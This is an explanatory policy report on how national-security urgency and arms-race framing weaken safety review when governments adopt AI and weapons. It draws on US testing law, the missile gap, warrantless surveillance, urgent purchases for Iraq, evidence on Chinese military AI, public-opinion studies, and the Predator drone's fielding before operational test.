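# How national-security urgency displaces safety review when governments adopt AI

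## What is safety review, and who can stop a government system from being fielded?

Governments check whether the technology they buy for soldiers, intelligence officers and border guards works and is secure, lawful and safe to use. Any of these checks is a safety review. Fielding a system means giving it to the people who will use it in real operations. Governments sometimes review a system before fielding it and sometimes afterward, when a review can limit harm but no longer prevent it.

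Officials who want to move faster often present a decision as a race or an emergency caused by an adversary. This urgency framing makes delay seem like the main danger. The officials may well be right, since troops who face a new kind of roadside bomb cannot wait years for a perfect answer. What they give up by hurrying depends on which checks the system would otherwise have faced and who could waive them.

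### One system, eight checks

The table shows the checks that an imaginary AI tool could face if the Pentagon were buying it. The tool reads drone video, intercepted signals and intelligence reports and gives an officer a ranked list of targets. The officer decides whether to strike. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. DOT&E is its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created to oversee tests independently of the buyers. GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

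| Check | Who performs it | Evidence it needs | Before or after fielding | Block or advise | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing | The supplier's engineers, often with government testers | Performance against the specification | Before | Advises the programme manager | Contract and Pentagon policy |
| Operational test | The military services' test agencies; DOT&E oversees the larger programmes | A field trial by ordinary users in realistic conditions | Usually before; sometimes after | Holds up full-rate production of major weapons; otherwise advises | Statute for major programmes, policy for others |
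| Authorization to operate | A designated official of the agency that runs the system | Security plan, results of security tests, known weaknesses | Before, with later renewals or monitoring | Can block | Statute on information security; policy for the approval step |
| Legal weapons review | A military or Pentagon lawyer | The weapon's design, effects and intended use | Before | An adverse opinion should block | Pentagon policy |
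| Privacy impact assessment | The agency that collects the data | What personal data it collects, why, and how it protects them | Before | Mainly discloses; a missing one can delay a system | Statute, with a national-security exemption |
| Congressional funding condition | Congress | A report or certification from the Pentagon | Either | Can block, by withholding money | Statute |
| GAO or inspector-general audit | Auditors outside the programme | Records, interviews, test data | Usually after | Advises | Statute |
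| Courts | Federal judges, once somebody sues | A legal claim and proof of injury | Usually after | Can block, by injunction | Constitution and statute |

Developer testing would show whether the tool finds vehicles in the imagery its engineers have. An operational test would have tired staff use it with patchy data, against an opponent who hides launchers and sets out decoys. The difference matters even for simple hardware. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) describes how DOT&E required soldiers to carry the Javelin anti-tank missile a realistic distance before firing it. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube. The Army traced the fault to a badly designed wiring harness, which it then redesigned.

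An authorization to operate is a responsible official's formal decision that a computer system's security risk is acceptable. The official could keep a system off military networks by refusing authorization. But the decision concerns intrusion and leaks, so a secure system can still make errors such as ranking a farm truck above a missile launcher.

The lawyer's review asks whether a new weapon can be used within the law of war. The United States never ratified the 1977 treaty that obliges its parties to review new weapons, so the American duty rests on the Pentagon's own directives. Our tool may not need this review, because software that only ranks targets is arguably not a weapon. If it could also engage those targets without further human action, it would be an autonomous weapon system, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 would add a review by senior officials. Privacy law would probably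 not require a review of our tool, because the E-Government Act of 2002, which created the privacy impact assessment, exempts national security systems from it.

Congress has the most power to stop a system, because no agency can lawfully spend money that Congress has withheld. One House defence bill would have limited purchases of the KC-46 refuelling aircraft until officials certified that its deficiencies had been corrected, according to Congress.wiki. Both chambers must vote for such a condition, and someone in Congress must know about the problem. Auditors provide much of that information, but agencies can reject their recommendations. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) made 13 recommendations on test policy, of which the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

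Judges can order an agency to stop, but a case about this tool might never reach them. A person on the target list probably would not know they were on it, the evidence would be secret, and American courts defer heavily to the military on operations. A company that lost the contract could get a hearing more easily, but its complaint would be about whether the competition was fair.

### Statutory and non-statutory requirements

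The last column of the table matters a great deal under pressure, because who can waive a requirement depends on whether it is statutory. A statutory requirement is a duty set by an act of Congress, and an official can waive it only where the act allows. A non-statutory requirement comes from an agency's own directive or policy, and the agency's leaders can waive or rewrite it. Congress made this distinction in the law on one of the faster buying routes, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. A programme manager who thinks a regulation adds delay for little value may seek an expedited waiver inside the Pentagon, but has to ask Congress to waive a statutory requirement. Guidance ranks below both kinds of requirement, and GAO describes it as generally optional.

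Most review bodies draw their authority from both statutes and executive-branch documents. DOT&E traces its current duties to four sections of Title 10, one section of a 2021 act and two Pentagon documents. The distinction between statutory and non-statutory duties became important in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office's staff. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), Hegseth justified the order by citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions".

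Even a statute does not guarantee safety review. Congress can write an exemption into the act, as it did for privacy assessments, or impose a duty but leave the responsible office understaffed.

### Why Congress created DOT&E

By 1983, reformers had been complaining about weapons testing for more than a decade. The Pentagon had already told each military service to assign operational testing to field commands independent of the developers, according to the National Academies. But the senior official for testing still reported to the under secretary in charge of developing weapons. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, listed the results: trials against easy targets, standards lowered after poor scores, and schedules cut short to speed up buying. One congressional staffer compared the Pentagon to students who write and grade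 their own exams.

Three senators, two of them Republicans, proposed an independent office in an amendment to the annual defence bill. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015) reports that a Republican-controlled Senate passed the amendment 91 to 5. Pentagon leaders objected vehemently, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*.

The objection that independent testing slows fielding dates back to DOT&E's creation. Asman accepted that the United States had to field weapons faster to keep up with Soviet modernization, but argued that an independent tester would delay only the weapons that did not work. This was too optimistic, because testing takes time and money even when a weapon passes. In the 1990s, service officials told GAO that much of the extra testing DOT&E wanted was unnecessary, or unrealistic given their resources.

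Congress gave the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independence from the officials who buy equipment and direct access to the Secretary of Defense. The governing statute, reproduced with its December 2025 amendments in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether typical military users could fight effectively with the equipment. One of the 2025 amendments requires the Director to make testing support the objectives of the acquisition system, while another requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

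The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* (text current to November 2026) sets out the sequence for a major weapon. The Director first approves the test plan and its funding in writing. The contractor's employees may take part in the test only if the Pentagon plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. Computer modelling or a study of design documents does not count as a test on its own. After the test, the Director reports whether it was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary and Congress receive identical reports. The Pentagon may not move from low-rate initial production, a small first batch, to full-rate production until both have received them.

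The Director can keep a test from starting by refusing to approve the plan, which also holds up full-rate production, but has no veto over the production decision. The law requires only a completed test and a delivered report, so a weapon that does badly can still go into full production if the Secretary is prepared to defend the decision. GAO reported in 1997 that DOT&E could not ensure that only proven systems went ahead. GAO also found, across 13 weapons, that the office's pressure made tests more thorough and more realistic than the services had proposed. Thirteen cases cannot show how often that changed the outcome of a war or saved a life, but the Javelin harness is the sort of fault that soldiers would otherwise have discovered in combat.

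The second limit, which matters more for AI, is that the statute holds back production but not use. If the Pentagon puts a major system into operational use before the production decision, the Director must report "as soon as practicable" afterwards. Production limits how many missiles soldiers get. Software has no production line, and a working program can be copied for almost nothing, so a check on production does little to delay a target-ranking tool.

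### Routes outside the ordinary checks

In any case, the tool would probably never count as a major programme. Congress reserves that label for programmes above $1 billion in research and testing or $4.5 billion in procurement, in 2024 dollars, unless the Secretary designates a smaller one. PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs* gives the definition as amended in December 2025, which also excludes highly sensitive classified programmes and those on two faster buying routes, the middle tier and the software pathway. The Director of DOT&E can still designate an excluded programme for oversight but is not required to, and the decision depends on having staff to spare.

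Congress created the faster routes partly because major programmes take so long. GAO calculated in 2025 that the expected time for 79 major programmes to deliver a first usable capability averaged about 12 years, which is longer than most commercial technologies stay current.

The urgent route is the most permissive. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*, in the version of December 2024, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must determine in writing that the need is urgent, for example because a documented deficiency has caused combat casualties or is likely to. A senior official may then waive almost any law or regulation on developing, testing, producing or fielding the system that would "unnecessarily impede" it. The aim is a contract within 15 days. Congress capped spending at $200 million a year for each of three kinds of emergency, and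 required notice to its defence committees and a short operational assessment under procedures that DOT&E prescribes. It also forbade any rule that would make a defect found in that assessment the determining factor in whether to deploy, though an official may still hold back a faulty system.

The middle tier covers projects that should take two to five years. It either produces a prototype that troops can use or buys proven equipment, with production starting within six months. Congress exempted these projects from the Pentagon's main acquisition directive, though managers must still evaluate performance. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), DOT&E staff said the military departments could use this route to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. This was a concern about incentives, without a count of programmes that had done so, but it led GAO to ask whether Congress should explicitly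 require oversight of middle-tier programmes.

Our tool would probably go through the software pathway, which aims to field new software within a year and update it at least annually. Pentagon leaders have made this the normal route. The Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* page tells programme offices to adopt it, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meeting the Software Challenge* reports that a Hegseth memo also steers all software programmes towards faster kinds of contract.

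A system on a fast route may still be tested. GAO found in 2025 that the Pentagon's test policies for software and urgent purchases were closer to good commercial practice, with repeated testing and early feedback from users, than its policies for major programmes were. But on the fast routes, a programme does not have to wait for an outsider's approval or report.

### How a frontier model differs from a weapon

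A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. If the target-ranking tool runs on one, three features make the tool harder to review than a missile.

The first is breadth. Testers can try a missile against the targets and weather its specification covers, but a model that ranks targets can also summarize intercepts, draft orders and write code, and staff will find uses that nobody listed in the test plan. Good results on one task are weak evidence of how the model will perform on another. DOT&E recognized part of this problem in its 2023 strategy plan, which called for updated guidance on testing AI-enabled systems.

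Suppliers also replace these models often, sometimes within months. After the Army made more than 50 design changes to the Javelin missile following its operational test in 1993, DOT&E insisted on another test before full-rate production in 1997. A new model can change a tool's behaviour far more than those design changes altered the missile, and the next model may arrive before testers have finished with the last.

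A supplier that runs an AI model on its own servers can retrain it, change what it refuses to do or retire it after delivery, without any action by the Pentagon. By contrast, an army that owns a missile controls its design, or at least knows when someone alters it. Unless the contract freezes the model's version, officers may be using a different model from the one that was tested.

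## How does a claim about an adversary weaken review, and how often is the claim right?

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of what they called securitization. A speaker with some authority, such as a president or a general, says that a danger threatens the existence of the state or of something else people value. If an audience accepts this claim, the speaker can take measures that the normal rules would have forbidden.

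If a minister warns about a rival's missiles but gets no new powers, the warning is only what Buzan and his colleagues call a securitizing move. They thought a move was more likely to succeed if the speaker held high office and the danger resembled things people already feared, such as tanks massing at a border. They also thought success usually had a downside, because an emergency cuts short the argument that ordinary politics allows. For a new weapon, the normal rules include the checks that could delay fielding. The audience that must accept the warning may be all of Congress or one deputy secretary who can sign a waiver.

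Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that securitization theory never made clear who the audience was, or how a researcher could tell that it had agreed. This is a serious gap for secret programmes, where the audience may be a dozen people with clearances. Didier Bigo and other members of the Paris School objected to the theory's emphasis on dramatic speeches, arguing that officials mostly extend security powers through routine work, such as adding a database or lengthening a watchlist. Other critics pointed out that the idea of normal politics fits a parliamentary democracy much better than a state whose ruler can always ignore the rules. Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit argued in 2020 that the idea also rested on racist assumptions, which Wæver and Buzan disputed.

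Buzan and his colleagues wanted to explain how an issue becomes a security issue, so they deliberately set aside whether the threat was real. The objection that matters most for safety review comes from Rita Floyd, who has written on when securitization is just. She replied that anyone judging an emergency measure has to ask whether the threat is real, because only a real threat can justify the measure.

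### Five routes to weaker review

Once the audience accepts the claim, officials can weaken a review in at least five ways. The most direct is to waive the rule. American law allows this for urgent purchases, and a board created under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy can waive non-statutory requirements. A waiver usually leaves a signed document that an auditor can find later.

Officials can also relabel a system so that the rule never applies. In 2004 the Pentagon began putting interceptor missiles into silos in Alaska to defend the country against a North Korean attack. It called the site a test bed and kept the programme under research and development rules, so the interceptors went on alert without the usual operational test.

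Moving approval to a lower official can also weaken review. The tests may stay the same, but someone closer to the programme decides whether the results are good enough. In 2015, Congress passed a law letting the military services approve most new major programmes, a decision that had often belonged to the Pentagon's central acquisition chief. The services know their own programmes better, but they also have more to lose if one is cancelled.

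Staff cuts can weaken review without changing its rules. Hegseth's 2025 cuts to DOT&E left intact the statutes under which the office approves test plans, but reduced the number of people available to read the plans, visit the trials and argue with the services about them.

Finally, a claim about an adversary can weaken review by giving a government reason to classify the evidence. Secrecy can protect sources and hide weaknesses from an enemy, but it also means fewer people can notice a mistake in the new system or in the threat assessment that justified it. Outsiders may not learn for years that there was anything to review.

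### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November a committee appointed by President Dwight Eisenhower warned that the Soviets might have a significant force of these missiles by 1959, before the United States could protect its bombers.

In a special estimate of December 1957, the intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have up to 10 prototype missiles ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In August 1958 they judged that the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest. The August figures described what Soviet industry could build if the country's leaders chose to, but politicians and journalists often treated them as forecasts. Senator John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of the 1960 presidential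 campaign.

The agencies had little evidence. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union by May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down and Eisenhower stopped the flights. Air Force analysts, whose service would operate most of the American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates, while Army and Navy analysts gave lower ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made things worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

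The Americans recovered the first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite in August 1960. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of the Soviet Union, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missile launchers and expected no marked increase in the following months. Historians now put the operational force at about four launchers, so even this estimate was probably too high. The United States was ahead. The analysts had been right that the Soviets could build the missile and had tested it first, but badly wrong about how many they would deploy.

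The Air Force was meanwhile building its own Atlas missiles and their launch sites before it had finished testing the design, a practice called concurrency. It had adopted concurrency in the mid-1950s because of warnings about Soviet missiles that came before the 1957 scare. After Sputnik, the government enlarged the Atlas force, and the Air Force declared the first missiles operational in September 1959 while test flights continued. Crews spent much of the next few years refitting sites to correct faults. The Air Force had retired all its Atlas missiles by 1965.

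### The President's Surveillance Program, 2001 to 2004

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain communications entering or leaving the country. A 1978 law normally required a warrant from a special court for such surveillance inside the United States. Bush's order let the agency skip the warrant when it had reason to think one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. The order also authorized other activities that remained secret for years.

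The order expired unless Bush renewed it about every 45 days. In principle this was a strong safeguard, because officials had to justify the programme each time. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), written jointly by the inspectors general of five agencies, describes how the renewals worked in practice.

Before each renewal, CIA analysts wrote a memorandum on the current terrorist threat. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph saying that terrorists had the ability and intention to attack the United States again, and recommending that Bush renew the programme. The chief of staff recalled that a senior White House official had supplied the original wording. CIA lawyers checked whether each draft made a compelling case for renewal, and asked the analysts for more threat information if it did not. Analysts in another office later took over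 the work, and people involved came to call the documents the "scary memos".

The memos described a real threat, but that did not show that warrantless interception was lawful or did much to reduce the threat. Very few people could raise either issue. In the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on the law, only John Yoo was cleared to know about the programme. He wrote the opinions supporting it, and his supervisor did not know it existed.

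Yoo left in May 2003. Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, who took over the legal work, found that Yoo's opinions had described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately and left out important legal authority. By March 2004 they had concluded that they could not support parts of the programme. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, so the decision fell to his deputy, James Comey, who refused to certify the renewal. On 10 March two senior White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask for his signature, but he also refused.

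Bush renewed the programme the next day with the White House counsel's signature in place of the attorney general's. Comey prepared to resign, as did Robert Mueller, the FBI director, and other officials. Within a week, Bush had agreed to change some activities and end others that the Justice Department considered unlawful.

Senior intelligence officials told the inspectors general that the programme was useful, but most of those interviewed had difficulty naming specific cases in which it had contributed directly to a counterterrorism success. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Some of its best results may be secret, so it may still have prevented attacks. But after more than two years of renewals, there was much stronger evidence of the danger than of the programme's value.

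### Roadside bombs in Iraq

Insurgents in Iraq began planting home-made bombs beside roads in 2003, and these bombs caused about half of American combat deaths there. Medics and bomb-disposal teams saw the threat every day, and commanders could count the attacks and examine the fragments, so nobody had to infer it from a foreign leader's boasts.

Congress created the power to make urgent military purchases in 2002, and in 2004 it added a waiver for shortages that had led to combat deaths. The Pentagon rushed thousands of radio jammers to Iraq to block the signals that set off many bombs, and later bought vehicles designed to survive the blasts.

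The jammers saved lives, but fielding them quickly caused problems. Rick Atkinson reported in the *Washington Post* series *Left of Boom* (2007) that jammers interfered with soldiers' own radios and with one another. In 2006 the Navy sent electronic-warfare specialists to help Army units use them. A long test programme in the United States would probably have found some of these faults, but soldiers would have died while it ran.

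An argument from urgency contains several claims, and some can be true while others are false. The Soviet missiles existed, but there were far fewer than forecast. Al-Qaeda was as dangerous as the memos described, but that did not determine whether the surveillance was legal. In Iraq, the danger was real, delay clearly cost lives, and the proposed equipment was meant to counter what was killing people. Iraq is therefore a much stronger case for skipping a check than the other two.

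The three cases suggest that a claim about an adversary deserves more trust when people in the field can check it, and less when it rests on estimates of a closed country or on memos written to support a decision. They cannot show how often such claims are right, because there are only three and they are not a random sample. Historians and investigators pay more attention to famous errors than to accurate warnings.

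### Does China field military AI with little regard for oversight?

The current American claim dates from June 2026, when President Donald Trump wrote in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that America's competitors were using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He named no country and cited no evidence, though American officials mention China most often. The same document orders "rigorous" testing of AI for national security. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees this as a retreat from the administration's 2025 talk of winning a race by removing regulatory barriers.

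China's military, the People's Liberation Army, is trying to obtain AI quickly. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 9,000 of the military's public requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. The military wanted software to find American ships and submarines, recommend targets and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most of the requests examined had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* adds that the military is adopting commercially available language models.

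These documents are better evidence of what the military wants than of what it has fielded, because a request for bids does not show that a company delivered the product or that the product worked. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, and they read the small budgets and short deadlines as signs of experiments and prototypes. Short deadlines are poor evidence of careless testing, since a good prototype programme may be just as quick.

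The civil-liberties part of Trump's claim has more support. The same requests included facial and gait recognition, tools to recover deleted data and deepfake technology, and some were for security work inside China. Probasco and colleagues concluded that the military was ready to use AI to greatly expand surveillance.

The official Chinese position on human oversight is the opposite of the American claim. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that weapons using AI must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so each government was presenting the other as reckless.

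China's military has told its own officers for years that a human commander keeps final authority over AI, which is stronger evidence than a single statement to the press. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles in the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the military's official newspaper. The number of articles stating this principle rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share of AI articles that included the statement went from about 5% to about 6%.

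Lim counted keywords in a newspaper that prints only what officials approve. The counts therefore show what the institution has publicly committed to, but not whether a commander under fire overrules the software or whether anyone tested it properly beforehand.

Chinese officers and researchers also publish concerns about AI's reliability, which suggests that they are not simply indifferent to it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers related to the military, and found that many decision-makers were starting to recognize major obstacles to using AI and weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Chinese defence experts quoted in an earlier CSET report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, doubted that their military could develop trustworthy AI systems.

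Much of the worry is about data. Lim found 77 newspaper articles in 2025 that linked AI to data quality or management, up from nine in 2018. One warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. Another described systems that score well in evaluation but perform badly afterwards, the problem operational tests are meant to find.

Practice may still fall short of doctrine. Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the military, has removed five of the six officers appointed in 2022 to the top military commission. Lim argues that Xi may hope AI will make up for commanders he does not trust, and Probasco and colleagues found that the military sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weak officers. Officers who are told to defer to a machine, or who doubt their own judgement, are unlikely to provide much oversight.

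On the public evidence, Trump was right about civil liberties but has not shown that China neglects human oversight of its weapons. American intelligence agencies may know more, but their evidence is classified, so outsiders can check the claim about oversight no better than the public could check claims of a missile gap in 1958.

Even if the claim is true, it is a weak reason to test less. Lim points out that officers who fear a purge have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and that software fed with their reports will repeat the exaggerations. China's military regulations of late 2025 warned against fabricated training results. An adversary that rushes unreliable AI into use could still be dangerous, especially if its systems misread a crisis, but rushing in response would not obviously help.

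The wider story of an AI race with China also has critics. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), says the account of China racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) comes almost entirely from actors associated with the United States. That account is different from Trump's claim, and doubts about one should not count as doubts about the other. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described the political appeal of invoking China: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Chinese officials and scholars also use the language of competition, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites scholars who think this language has influenced how China regulates AI companies.

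### Does arms-race framing change public opinion?

The public rarely decides whether a programme gets a waiver, and none of the studies below tested the officials who do. Public opinion still matters because it affects what elected politicians think they can fund or excuse.

In 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz published an early experiment on autonomous weapons. Participants who read that the weapons were necessary, for instance to protect American troops, supported them more than participants who read no such argument. Horowitz acknowledged in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that the participants were a convenience sample that did not represent the population. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Charli Carpenter objected that he had tested only arguments favourable to the weapons and none about dead civilians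 or malfunctioning robots. Horowitz replied that baseline opinion was already hostile to the weapons, so the interesting test was whether anything could shift it.

Polls show much more support for military AI when the question mentions an adversary. Brookings asked 2,000 American internet users in 2018 whether the United States should develop AI for warfare. 30% said yes, rising to 45% if adversaries were already doing so. In a 2025 Gallup poll, support for American autonomous weapons rose from 39% to 53% if other countries had developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that this shift closely matched the way defence officials talk about competition with China.

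A rise of 14 or 15 percentage points can turn a minority into a majority, as it did in the Gallup poll. But these polls asked people to suppose that an adversary already had the weapons. They did not randomly assign people to hear a politician claim this, so they cannot show how many would believe the claim.

The most direct experiment on a race with China found a much smaller effect. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults and randomly assigned some of them to read a short message. One message quoted a national-security official saying the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, but it barely changed support for military AI. Another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and it reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%.

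The study's design may partly explain the weak effect of the "stay ahead" message. Everyone in the study, including people who read no message, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the researchers were comparing strong race framing with mild race framing. The results are also more than seven years old, and Americans have had much more experience with AI since then.

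A more recent experiment, *Mind over Metal* by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, studied public support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people's answers did not differ significantly between a terrorist group and an aggressive state as the enemy, but they did change when people were told about the risk of hitting the wrong target. *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, by Zhang and Zu, reports a 2025 pilot with 199 Americans. Foreign ownership of a technology lowered support for encouraging its use by 0.58 points, about half a standard deviation. The effect is sizeable, but the sample was very small, and the pilot tested the effect of who owns a technology, not whether people think their country should rush to build one.

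People's existing views may matter more than any message in shaping their support for military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Belief in the benefits of AI was the strongest predictor of support for its military use, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. The researchers were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. They suggest that some respondents may regard a dangerous technology as one their country needs. This was a correlation, so it cannot show that frightening people about AI would increase their support for its military use.

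Support for regulation seems harder to change. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 American voters, in which a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if those rules might let China take the lead. The firm found much the same among 2,299 voters a year earlier. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment across seven countries in which people, on average, favoured safety over innovation when choosing between sets of AI rules, though the experiment did not test the effect of framing AI as a race.

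In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Confidence that the country is comfortably ahead does not explain this, since respondents were about three times as likely to call China more advanced in AI as to say this of the United States.

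## What happened to testing when drones were rushed into service?

The Predator, a drone flown by a pilot on the ground, spent more than four years on military operations before the Air Force put it through an operational test. It began as an advanced concept technology demonstration, in which a company builds a few prototypes, military units try them, and officials then decide whether to buy more. Normally the military first writes down what it needs.

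General Atomics won the Predator contract in 1994 and flew the first aircraft that June. The Air Force sent Predators to Bosnia in 1996 and kept some overseas from then on. In the 1999 Kosovo war, they flew more than 50 sorties to help find targets. Officials gave this history in the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2001), and one admitted that the aircraft existed before anyone started drafting its requirements.

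The Predator's operational test took place in late 2000. Air Combat Command's *RQ-1 Predator Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Test Support Plan* (2000) scheduled the lead-in flights for 16 to 18 October. Thomas Christie, the head of DOT&E, reported the results in September 2001. The watchdog group POGO published a summary at the end of October, when American forces were already using Predators in Afghanistan.

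Christie found the system "not operationally effective or suitable", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*. "Effective" means that the aircraft can do its mission, and "suitable" means that units can keep it running and use it day to day. Rain degraded communications and made targets harder to locate accurately, according to CounterPunch's *Flying Blind* (2001), a critical article on the findings. The aircraft also could not do its job at night, and it flew low and slowly enough to be easy to shoot down. On suitability, DOT&E's *FY 2001 Annual Report* (2002) lists poor reliability, difficult maintenance, controls poorly suited to their users, and trouble working with other systems.

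Testers had already found many of the same faults between 1995 and 2000, but the programme had not fixed them. Crews instead worked around them, for example by flying only in perfect weather, as AccessWDUN reported.

The Air Force replied that the test had used the original demonstration aircraft, and that it had since fitted better engines and sensors. It also objected that Christie had judged the Predator against requirements written after the aircraft was built. When reporters raised an earlier finding that a target's reported position could be wrong by as much as a kilometre, an official said the error was no longer "hundreds of meters, like it used to be", but gave no figure. The Air Force's own testers had been less critical and considered the programme troubled but good enough, according to Inside Defense's *Predator UAV given poor review*.

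The complaint about an old aircraft is fair, but the Air Force had chosen to deploy first and test later. New engines also do not explain why faults that testers had already reported remained in 2000. By the time Christie reported, there was little left to decide because the Air Force had received 68 aircraft and expected the last two of its 12 Predator systems, each designed to have four aircraft, within three months.

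### Arming the Predator

During the Kosovo war the Air Force removed one of the Predator's cameras to fit a laser that could guide other aircraft's bombs, but the war ended before crews could use it. In 2001 engineers modified the wings to carry two Hellfire missiles. The government first checked that an armed drone would comply with the 1987 treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Crews then fired at fixed targets, including an old tank, from as high as 15,000 feet.

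Many missiles hit. A couple landed about 12 feet behind the tank because laser light was reflecting off the ground there, and one missed by a long way after it malfunctioned. The engineers had worried about the light composite wings but found little damage. They had planned to test moving targets next, but they ran out of money.

The Predator's operational test in 2000 covered only the unarmed aircraft, so the armed version was used in combat without an operational test. A Predator fired a missile in Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, the first night of the war. A year later the CIA used one to destroy a moving car in Yemen.

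By the end of October 2001, the Air Force had lost 19 of its 68 Predators. An official at a briefing said many had crashed because pilots saw only what a forward-facing camera showed them and found landing hard. Another official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that most had gone down over enemy territory, where the Air Force often could not tell whether an enemy had shot an aircraft down or its radio link had failed.

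Commanders wanted the Predator anyway. It could stay up for more than 24 hours and send live video to a headquarters, and it had no crew on board to be killed in a crash. One official said regional commanders were "begging for more Predators". Scott Swanson, an Air Force test pilot quoted by FlightGlobal in 2001, praised its value to commanders in the field. The Air Force kept flying Predators until 2018.

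Christie and the commanders could both be right, because he compared the Predator with its requirements and they compared it with having nothing like it. The officials at the briefing said he never suggested that the Air Force stop using it. An earlier test whose results had to be acted on might have led to better controls and fewer crashes. But if the Air Force had kept every Predator at home until the aircraft passed, commanders would have gone without its video over Kosovo.

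Christie did not want slower fielding either. In the annual report he called for faster testing and for an end to the military services' power to waive parts of a test without DOT&E's agreement. In late 2001 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the Pentagon to speed up Global Hawk, a larger reconnaissance drone. Its sensors had crashed repeatedly during a deployment to Australia that spring, and each restart took about 20 minutes.

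The Air Force later planned much the same approach for the Predator's successor, the Reaper. In 2004 it intended to buy 23 of 55 aircraft, and field some of them, before the operational test. The problem extended beyond drones. Of the 14 systems DOT&E reported on in fiscal year 2004, two were not effective and seven were not suitable, and the office warned that more systems were reaching troops despite poor suitability results. In fiscal year 2010 DOT&E filed a legally required report on the early fielding of the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship.

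### Which autonomous weapons need senior approval?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can choose their own targets, unlike the Predator, whose crew chose them. It was first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023 by the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and adds a review by senior officials for some systems, but it does not ban these weapons.

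The 2023 text leaves less room for a programme like the Predator's. It requires the military services to test these weapons realistically whichever buying route they use, and its definition of fielding explicitly includes prototypes and technology demonstrations that go into operational use.

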